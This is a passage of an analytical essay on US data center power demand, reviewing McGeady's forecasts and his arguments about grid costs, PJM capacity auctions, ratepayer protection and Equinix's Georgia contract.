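They concluded from this that the country had effectively no spare capacity, and that every new gigawatt of data centers needed a new gigawatt of effective capacity in the same region. Coal plant closures made this worse, because utilities had to replace the lost capacity before they could serve new customers. They therefore welcomed the delays in coal retirements, though 70 percent of the coal fleet was at least 40 years old and would have to close eventually.

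McGeady and his colleagues expected gas, solar and batteries to meet nearly all new demand until 2030, but their own numbers make it unclear whether these would be enough. The largest count of planned gas plants was a little over 70 GW, or 55 GW of effective capacity. Five more years of solar at 2024's record pace of 30 GW a year would add about 20 GW of effective capacity. The total of 75 GW is less than the 92 GW of data center growth they list for 2024 to 2030, even without counting the capacity needed to replace old coal plants. Batteries and restarted reactors would narrow the gap.

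The rule of one new gigawatt for each gigawatt of demand assumes that a data center must have full power even when the grid is most strained. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply another 76 GW if data centers cut their annual use by 0.25 percent at the right times, equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year. Operators would need backup power or work they could postpone, and Ostrovsky notes that they would already be doing this if it were easy. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to the difficulty of getting electricity to data centers, not to a national shortage.

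### Permits, co-location and nuclear hubs

For the years to 2030, McGeady and his co-authors mainly wanted the government to remove obstacles. They asked the Trump administration to use its emergency powers to speed up permits for power plants (including offshore wind), gas pipelines and transmission lines, with priority for Northern Virginia. They thought emergency orders to keep coal plants open would rarely be necessary, since rising prices already gave owners a reason to delay closing them.

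Congress has moved more slowly. The House passed a permitting bill, the SPEED Act, in December 2025, nine months after the paper came out, and sent it to the Senate.

Co-location, which means siting a data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly, was a harder question. McGeady and his co-authors saw no problem with it when the plant is new. But if a data center takes 1 GW from an existing nuclear plant, the grid loses 950 MW of effective capacity, just as if that part of the plant had shut down. Prices in PJM's capacity market would rise sharply. FERC had rejected one such proposal, for Amazon's campus at the Susquehanna nuclear plant, but on narrow grounds that left the general question open.

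McGeady and his co-authors suggested letting DOE approve these deals case by case until about 2030. One option was to approve a deal only if it came with firm plans and money to start building an equal amount of new generation. This is close to the additionality requirement that McGeady had opposed in 2024, except that the new power would not have to be clean.

The weakness is that the data center would take its power at once, while the authors thought a gas plant ordered in 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030. Other customers could be short of power for years in between. FERC later dealt with the question through the rules of the grid operator PJM instead. In December 2025, it ordered PJM to offer co-located data centers new kinds of transmission service, including service that PJM can interrupt.

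McGeady and his coauthors hoped to rely on nuclear power in the 2030s. They proposed "nuclear computation hubs", each with at least 2 GW of reactors and a 2 GW data center. A state energy office, a data center company and a power company would apply together, and the winners would get federal loan guarantees, faster permits, and grants to prepare the site. Gas, solar and batteries could power the data center while the reactors were being built.

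DOE would also sign contracts to buy power from new reactors, then resell it to technology companies or utilities as the plants neared completion. The goal was to have 10 GW under construction by 2030, or about nine reactors of the Vogtle design. DOE would pay market prices, and the contracts would not insure against cost overruns. A guaranteed buyer makes it easier to borrow, but the companies would still bear the risk of overruns, which McGeady had said in 2024 was stopping them from ordering reactors.

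The authors pointed out that the country built 43 reactors between 1982 and 1991. Utilities had ordered most of those reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, so the example also shows how long a nuclear program takes. Their other main request was federal money for grid upgrades, so that ratepayers wouldn't have to pay the full cost.

### The sceptics

*Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), published a month before the March paper, found no sign of explosive growth in national electricity use. Americans had used less electricity in 2023 than in 2022. Forecasts showed growth, but utilities' forecasts had usually been too high. Developers also approach several utilities about one project, as McGeady had warned in 2024. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips in question, paid for the February report, so the funders' interests don't explain which side each group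 took.

The two groups disagreed most about efficiency. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly needed much less computing than its rivals. McGeady and his co-authors expected cheaper AI to attract so many more users that total demand would rise anyway. Koomey and colleagues replied that this happens only when a technology's benefits are large compared with its cost. Data centers' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, but it hardly grew from 2010 to 2018, after the industry turned to efficiency.

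The energy analyst Amory Lovins warned of a worse outcome, in which companies overbuild by hundreds of billions of dollars. Lovins (2025) recalled that in 1999 the coal industry expected information technology to need half the nation's electricity by 2020.

These are good reasons to distrust a forecast, but they are mostly evidence about the past, and more recent evidence goes against the sceptics. Grid power supplied to American data centers rose 25 percent in 2025 to 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global, which had forecast 58 GW. Koomey and colleagues had used 8 percent of national electricity in 2030 as an extreme case for data centers. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), now has a low case of 9 percent and a high case of 17 percent. Part of that difference arises because the sceptics assumed that cars and heating would also use much more electricity,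 which makes the data center share smaller.

### The forecasts against 2026 data

The two-year scenario has already proved wrong. The largest cloud companies' capital spending rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. These totals include foreign projects and some spending unrelated to AI, but the 2026 total is still well above the $500 billion a year that McGeady and his co-authors expected at the end of the decade.

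Power demand is closer to their top case. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030 would bring demand to about 7 GW in 2025 and 11 GW in 2026. Our World in Data estimates that AI-focused data centers probably use about 2 percent of American electricity, which is an average draw of around 9 GW. Ostrovsky calculates that they could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. The top case therefore looks roughly right about gigawatts but much too low on dollars, as the comparison with Stargate would suggest.

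Their energy estimate is the least reliable of the main figures. In the March paper, they estimate that "over 80 GW" of new data centers would use more than 800 TWh a year, but 80 GW running at full power all year would use 700 TWh. The 800 probably comes from the 92 GW of growth in the paper's regional table, which would use 806 TWh at full power. In the shorter joint piece, they give "well over 400 TWh" for the same 80 GW.

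Adding each figure to the 184 TWh that EPRI estimates data centers used in 2024 makes it comparable with two 2026 forecasts. The second, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), is given as shares of national electricity. The table converts these shares to TWh using a national total of 4,400 TWh, about what EPRI's figures imply.

| Forecast | U.S. data center use in 2030, TWh |
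|---|---|
| McGeady and colleagues, March 2025 | 980 or more |
| CSIS, shorter joint piece | 580 or more |
| EPRI | 380 to 790 |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 420 to 670, with a central estimate of 520 |

The March figure is higher than anything in the newer forecasts, while the shorter piece's figure fits within both ranges. They differ because data centers use much less than their maximum power. S&P Global's figures imply about 52 GW of data centers in 2024, and 184 TWh is an average draw of 21 GW, or 40 percent of that capacity. The two sources may not count the same buildings, but the gap is too big to reasonably assume that data centers run at full power all the time.

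The agreement between the two 2025 papers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because McGeady and his co-authors adjusted their model to fit data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, then took the March paper's 80 GW from the same firm's list of projects. EPRI advises treating announced capacity as a sign of what is in the pipeline, not as a forecast of near-term peak demand. The IEA thinks shortages of equipment and chips have made the most aggressive scenarios for the next few years less likely, though it sees room for faster growth after 2030.

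Planners are still raising their demand forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported that NERC, the North American grid watchdog, expects summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 GW in ten years, a 69 percent larger increase than it projected a year earlier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) reports that American utilities have increased their five-year spending plans by 20 percent in a year. The utilities will try to recover that money from their customers even if some of the data centers never open.

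## Who should pay for the grid: his arguments from 2024 to 2026

In *Strategic Perspectives on U.S. Electric Demand Growth*, an undated commentary for CSIS, McGeady argued that the hard part of serving new demand was policy. He said the technology existed and investors were eager, but "all investment eventually lands on a ratepayer bill", so the task was to build a bigger grid without raising rates to match. He must have written the commentary between May and December 2024, because he called FERC's Order 1920 recent and was waiting for a forecast due that December.

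He saw underbuilding as the main danger, and one that is easy to miss. Utilities can make large customers wait until there is enough power for them, so he expected a shortage to keep factories and data centers from opening more than to cause blackouts. Overbuilding worried him much less because he thought it was unlikely given the forecasts, and because the surplus of one decade would be "a resource gift for the next".

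Earlier ratepayers pay for that benefit, as they did for the spare capacity on the 1969 network. If a line costs $100 million a year and demand takes ten years to arrive, they will have paid $1 billion by then.

McGeady worried more that utilities were spending on the wrong things. They were spending roughly $25 billion a year on transmission and distribution, and he wrote that 90 percent of it went to local and reliability projects that added little or no capacity. He also claimed that these projects receive no regulatory or policy oversight, which is hard to reconcile with his own 2023 account of utilities taking local lines to state commissions for approval. And replacing a line may prevent outages even if the new one carries no more power. He argued more convincingly that utilities should install higher-capacity equipment whenever they replace a line, since they already have the land.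 About 70 percent of transmission lines are more than 25 years old.

### Spreading fixed costs over more sales

McGeady responded to worries about household bills by arguing that the grid needed rebuilding anyway and that growing electricity sales would "dilute" the cost. He called the claim that big industry forces investment onto household bills a flawed framing.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 TWh, so that each megawatt-hour has to recover $50. Data centers then ask for another 5 TWh:

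| What happens | Fixed costs per year | Sales | Fixed cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centers | $1.0 billion | 20 TWh | $50 |
| The existing grid has room for them | $1.0 billion | 25 TWh | $40 |
| They need new plants and lines costing $400 million a year | $1.4 billion | 25 TWh | $56 |
| The utility builds for them, but they never open | $1.4 billion | 20 TWh | $70 |

The argument works as long as the new equipment costs less than $250 million a year, or $50 per new megawatt-hour. Above that, the average rises. In other work from 2025, McGeady and his co-authors thought the country had effectively no spare generating capacity, which makes the favorable case look uncommon.

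Regulators can also charge the data centers separately. If the data centers pay the whole $400 million, everyone else still pays $50. That protects other customers, but it doesn't give them the falling rates McGeady predicts. Rates fall only if the data centers also pay part of the old costs.

In North Dakota, an example of the favorable case, rates fell by nearly 1 cent per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2024, at least partly because of data centers, according to Latham & Watkins' *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026). Long Lam and Natalie Northrup of the Brattle Group, a consultancy, looked at a wider set of circumstances and found that a large new customer can cut other people's rates by up to 6 percent or raise them by up to 9 percent, and that regulators control most of the factors that determine the effect (both interviewed in Roberts (2026), *The truth about data centers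 and electricity prices*).

Regulators can set what a data center owes if it never opens or closes early. In 2025, Ohio's regulators approved a tariff that requires new data centers above 25 MW to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026) counts 77 such large-customer tariffs, proposed or in force, across 36 states. In the last row of the table, an 85 percent minimum would cover $340 million of the $400 million, and other customers would pay $53 instead of $70. But McGeady put the life of a transmission line at 50 to 80 years, so somebody has to pay for it long after a 12-year commitment ends.

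Georgia Power has made a promise based on the idea of spreading costs. It agreed to put at least $15 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household's rates from 2029 to 2031, up from $8.50, according to The Current's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026). Bills could still rise if storm damage and fuel costs outweigh the reduction.

### The PJM auctions

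PJM's July 2024 capacity auction was an early test of how demand growth affects bills when supply is tight. In most zones, the price of having one megawatt of effective capacity available for a day rose from $28.92 to $269.92, and the total cost of capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. A household responsible for 2 kilowatts of peak demand would pay about $176 more a year if its supplier passed on the full increase.

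CSIS published McGeady's reading of the result on August 14. He thought the most important cause was a change in PJM's rules. After a winter storm in 2022, PJM lowered its rating for the most efficient type of gas plant from nearly 100 percent to 79 percent, so 10 GW of these plants counted as 7.9 GW. Coal retirements and growing demand also contributed.

PJM's independent market monitor attributed much more of the cost to data centers. It calculated that without existing and expected data centers, the auction would have cost $9.3 billion less than the actual $14.7 billion.

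The monitor and McGeady could both be right. Suppose a hypothetical region has 100 GW of cheap supply and 95 GW of demand. New ratings cut the supply to 97 GW, and data centers raise demand to 99 GW. Either change alone would leave enough cheap supply, but together they leave the region 2 GW short and the price jumps. Since undoing either change would prevent the whole jump, an analyst could reasonably blame all of it on the ratings or on the data centers.

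McGeady's forecast was less accurate than his diagnosis. He told CSIS readers that high prices would attract new plants and delay some retirements, and that prices "should clear lower in the coming years". Some owners did keep coal plants open. But prices reached a cap of about $329 in the July 2025 auction and a new cap of about $333 in the December auction, which left PJM 6.6 GW short of its reliability target.

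Part of the reason is timing. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, but it had fallen behind schedule, and the July 2024 auction covered a year that began only ten months later, too soon for anyone to build a gas plant. Demand also kept growing, and by March 2025 McGeady and his co-authors were themselves warning that a gas turbine ordered then might not run until 2030.

The industry replies that data centers pay their own costs. Josh Levi, president of the trade group Data Center Coalition, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that its members were committed to paying the full cost of their service, and cited a Virginia audit that found data centers there already did. In May 2026 the coalition released a review by the consultancy E3 of more than ten studies. E3 found no historical evidence that data centers raise household bills under existing rates, but it also linked roughly half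 of PJM's recent capacity price rise to them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). The market monitor's estimates also attribute to data centers about half of the total cost of the three auctions from July 2024 to December 2025.

Those two findings are compatible, because a data center can pay every charge on its own bill and still raise the auction price for its neighbors. At the July 2024 price, a 200 MW data center would pay about $17.6 million more a year for capacity than before. That money goes to power plant owners and doesn't reimburse the household paying $176 more.

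Even the claim that data centers cover their own costs is disputed. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), which reviews nearly 50 state proceedings, casts doubt on whether utilities keep those costs off other customers' bills. It identifies secret contracts as one way those customers could end up paying.

### Federal money for shared lines

By March 2025, McGeady was treating household bills as more of a problem. He and his co-authors wrote in their second CSIS paper that electricity prices had recently risen faster than inflation, and they called limiting the cost to existing ratepayers "a key area for attention".

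They proposed dividing the bill by type of equipment. Regulators can easily assign the cost of a power plant to the one data center that needs it. The costs of substations and high-voltage lines are harder to assign, because this equipment carries power to many customers and its benefits are widely spread. They wanted federal money to "reduce or eliminate" what ratepayers pay for such projects when the projects help the country compete in AI.

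The money would come first from the Grid Resilience and Innovation Partnerships program, a $10.5 billion Department of Energy fund that had already paid out $7.6 billion for 105 projects. They wanted it to spend the rest on high-voltage equipment that helps data centers connect quickly. They put the remainder at $2.4 billion, though their figures leave $2.9 billion, and said this was far too little and Congress would have to add more.

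They also wanted the federal government to have the power to approve routes for nationally important power lines and pipelines, and they thought it should help pay when it used that power. Their example was the Piedmont Reliability Project, a line in Maryland that would bring more power to Northern Virginia's data centers. PJM had approved the line, but it faced political opposition in Maryland.

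Nearly every ratepayer is also a taxpayer, so federal funding mostly changes how the cost is shared. It spreads the cost across the whole country. Because most federal revenue comes from taxes on income and wages, people's shares also depend more on their income than on their electricity use. That may well be fairer to a poor household beside a data center cluster, but it also charges people in states that get no benefit from the line.

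The larger objection is that some of the federal money would help the data centers. Suppose a shared line costs $600 million, and regulators would normally charge $200 million of that to data centers and $400 million to everyone else. A federal grant for half the cost, shared in the same proportions, would save other customers $200 million and the data centers $100 million. Congress could avoid this by reserving the grant for other customers, but McGeady and his co-authors did not propose that.

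### Equinix's Georgia contract and the White House pledge

McGeady's employer, Equinix, has since agreed to pay for some of this equipment. On August 6, 2026, Equinix (2026) announced a contract with Central Georgia Electric Membership Corporation, a nonprofit cooperative that will supply its planned data center in Hampton, Georgia. Equinix will pay up front for a new high-voltage substation, two high-voltage transmission lines, and early engineering work. It will also cover what the cooperative spends on further grid upgrades and new generation for the site, including unforeseen costs.

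Under the main contract, a 20-year "take-or-pay" agreement, Equinix pays the cooperative's full cost of serving the demand Equinix has contracted for, even if it uses less. This addresses the worst case in the table above, in which a utility builds for a customer who never arrives. The announcement doesn't give the site's demand in megawatts or what Equinix expects to pay, so the size of the risk the company has taken on is unclear.

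Equinix presented the deal as a way to keep its commitment to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary pledge that the White House launched with seven technology companies on March 4, 2026. Signers promise to "build, bring, or buy" new power for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades they need. Broadband Breakfast reported that 327 organizations had signed by late November, including Equinix and 47 other data center companies. The Georgia cooperative is also on the White House's list of signers.

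In 2024, McGeady objected to additionality on the grounds that buyers would only compete for a limited supply. That objection partly applies to the promise of new power as well. If manufacturers can make only so many gas turbines, a data center company that buys one may be taking it from a utility.

The Georgia deal and the 2025 paper both aim to keep grid costs off other customers' bills, but the paper proposes that taxpayers pay for shared lines, while the deal charges Equinix. The paper favored public money on the grounds that nobody can fairly assign the cost of a network to one customer. Equinix agreed to pay for two transmission lines anyway, while saying that the work would also make the regional grid more reliable.

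So the deal weakens the case for subsidizing substations and lines that a utility builds mainly for one data center. It has little bearing on a project like Piedmont, where many data centers and other customers would share the line and no single customer has much reason to pay for the whole line.

Neither document states McGeady's present opinion. The paper had four authors, and the announcement quotes Adrian Anderson, Equinix's head of global energy, rather than McGeady. McGeady leads the company's power policy, so he may have worked on the contract, but there is no public evidence that he did. He is not known to have said whether he still supports federal funding.

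Equinix shares one of McGeady's older arguments, that large users can lower everyone's electricity bills. The company and the utility PG&E made this argument at an opening ceremony in San Jose, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Utilities Have a Solution to Soaring Energy Prices*. McGeady had made it while he was at CSIS, before he worked for a company that benefits from it.

### The December 2026 panel

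On December 1, 2026, McGeady was due to speak on a panel called "The Data Center Power Crisis and Ratepayer Protection" at the National Press Club in Washington. Broadband Breakfast organized the conference and published the profile that announced him as a speaker, so the profile was partly publicity for the event. No public report of his remarks has appeared, and Broadband Breakfast offers the full video only to paying members.

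The other three panelists had taken clear positions beforehand. Levi did not want Congress to single out data centers, and had objected when a House committee narrowed the Ratepayer Protection Act to data centers of 100 MW or more. The bill would require state commissions to consider charging such customers the full cost of the upgrades they cause, though states could decline. The House passed it 417 to 3 in September 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked it.

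Tony Clark, a former FERC commissioner who runs NARUC, the state regulators' association, wanted states to keep control of retail rates. He had warned Congress in May about "a potential unprecedented assertion of federal jurisdiction" over how some large customers connect to the grid.

Tashia Roberson-Wing attended on behalf of Representative Greg Landsman, whose No Harm Data Centers Act is the bill that would move authority over large data centers' retail rates from the states to FERC. Landsman doesn't trust voluntary commitments like the White House pledge. "A handshake and a promise from these tech companies is not enough," he said, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tashia Roberson-Wing, a Landsman Aide, Speaks for Making Data Center Grid Upgrades* (2026).

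Landsman described his bill more mildly at the conference, saying that state regulators would continue their work while FERC enforced national standards. But Saxena (2026) pointed out in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* that the text gives FERC "sole authority to approve rates and charges" for those data centers. Landsman plans to fold the bill into a larger one after Democrats take control of the House in January. The current version exempts cooperatives, so it would not cover Equinix's contract in Georgia.

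McGeady's published views are closest to Clark's. He and his 2025 co-authors wrote that Washington should give state policymakers better options "rather than radically altering this framework", as Landsman's bill would. He wrote that before he joined Equinix and before most of the new state tariffs existed.

FERC has been working on a way to connect data centers without expanding the grid as much. On June 18, 2026, it ordered grid operators to justify their existing rules for large customers or change them. Among other things, it wanted new "non-firm" services, under which a data center agrees to limit its use when the grid is strained. McGeady's argument about spreading costs works best for customers like these. Planners size the grid for the hours of highest demand, so a customer who can cut back in those hours adds sales without adding as much cost.

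The service may suit some data centers better than others. A company training an AI model can sometimes pause the work. Equinix's tenants include banks and telecom networks, which may not accept an interruption at any price. Each site would need enough backup power to supply its tenants during an interruption, or a contract that lets it cut power to some of them.
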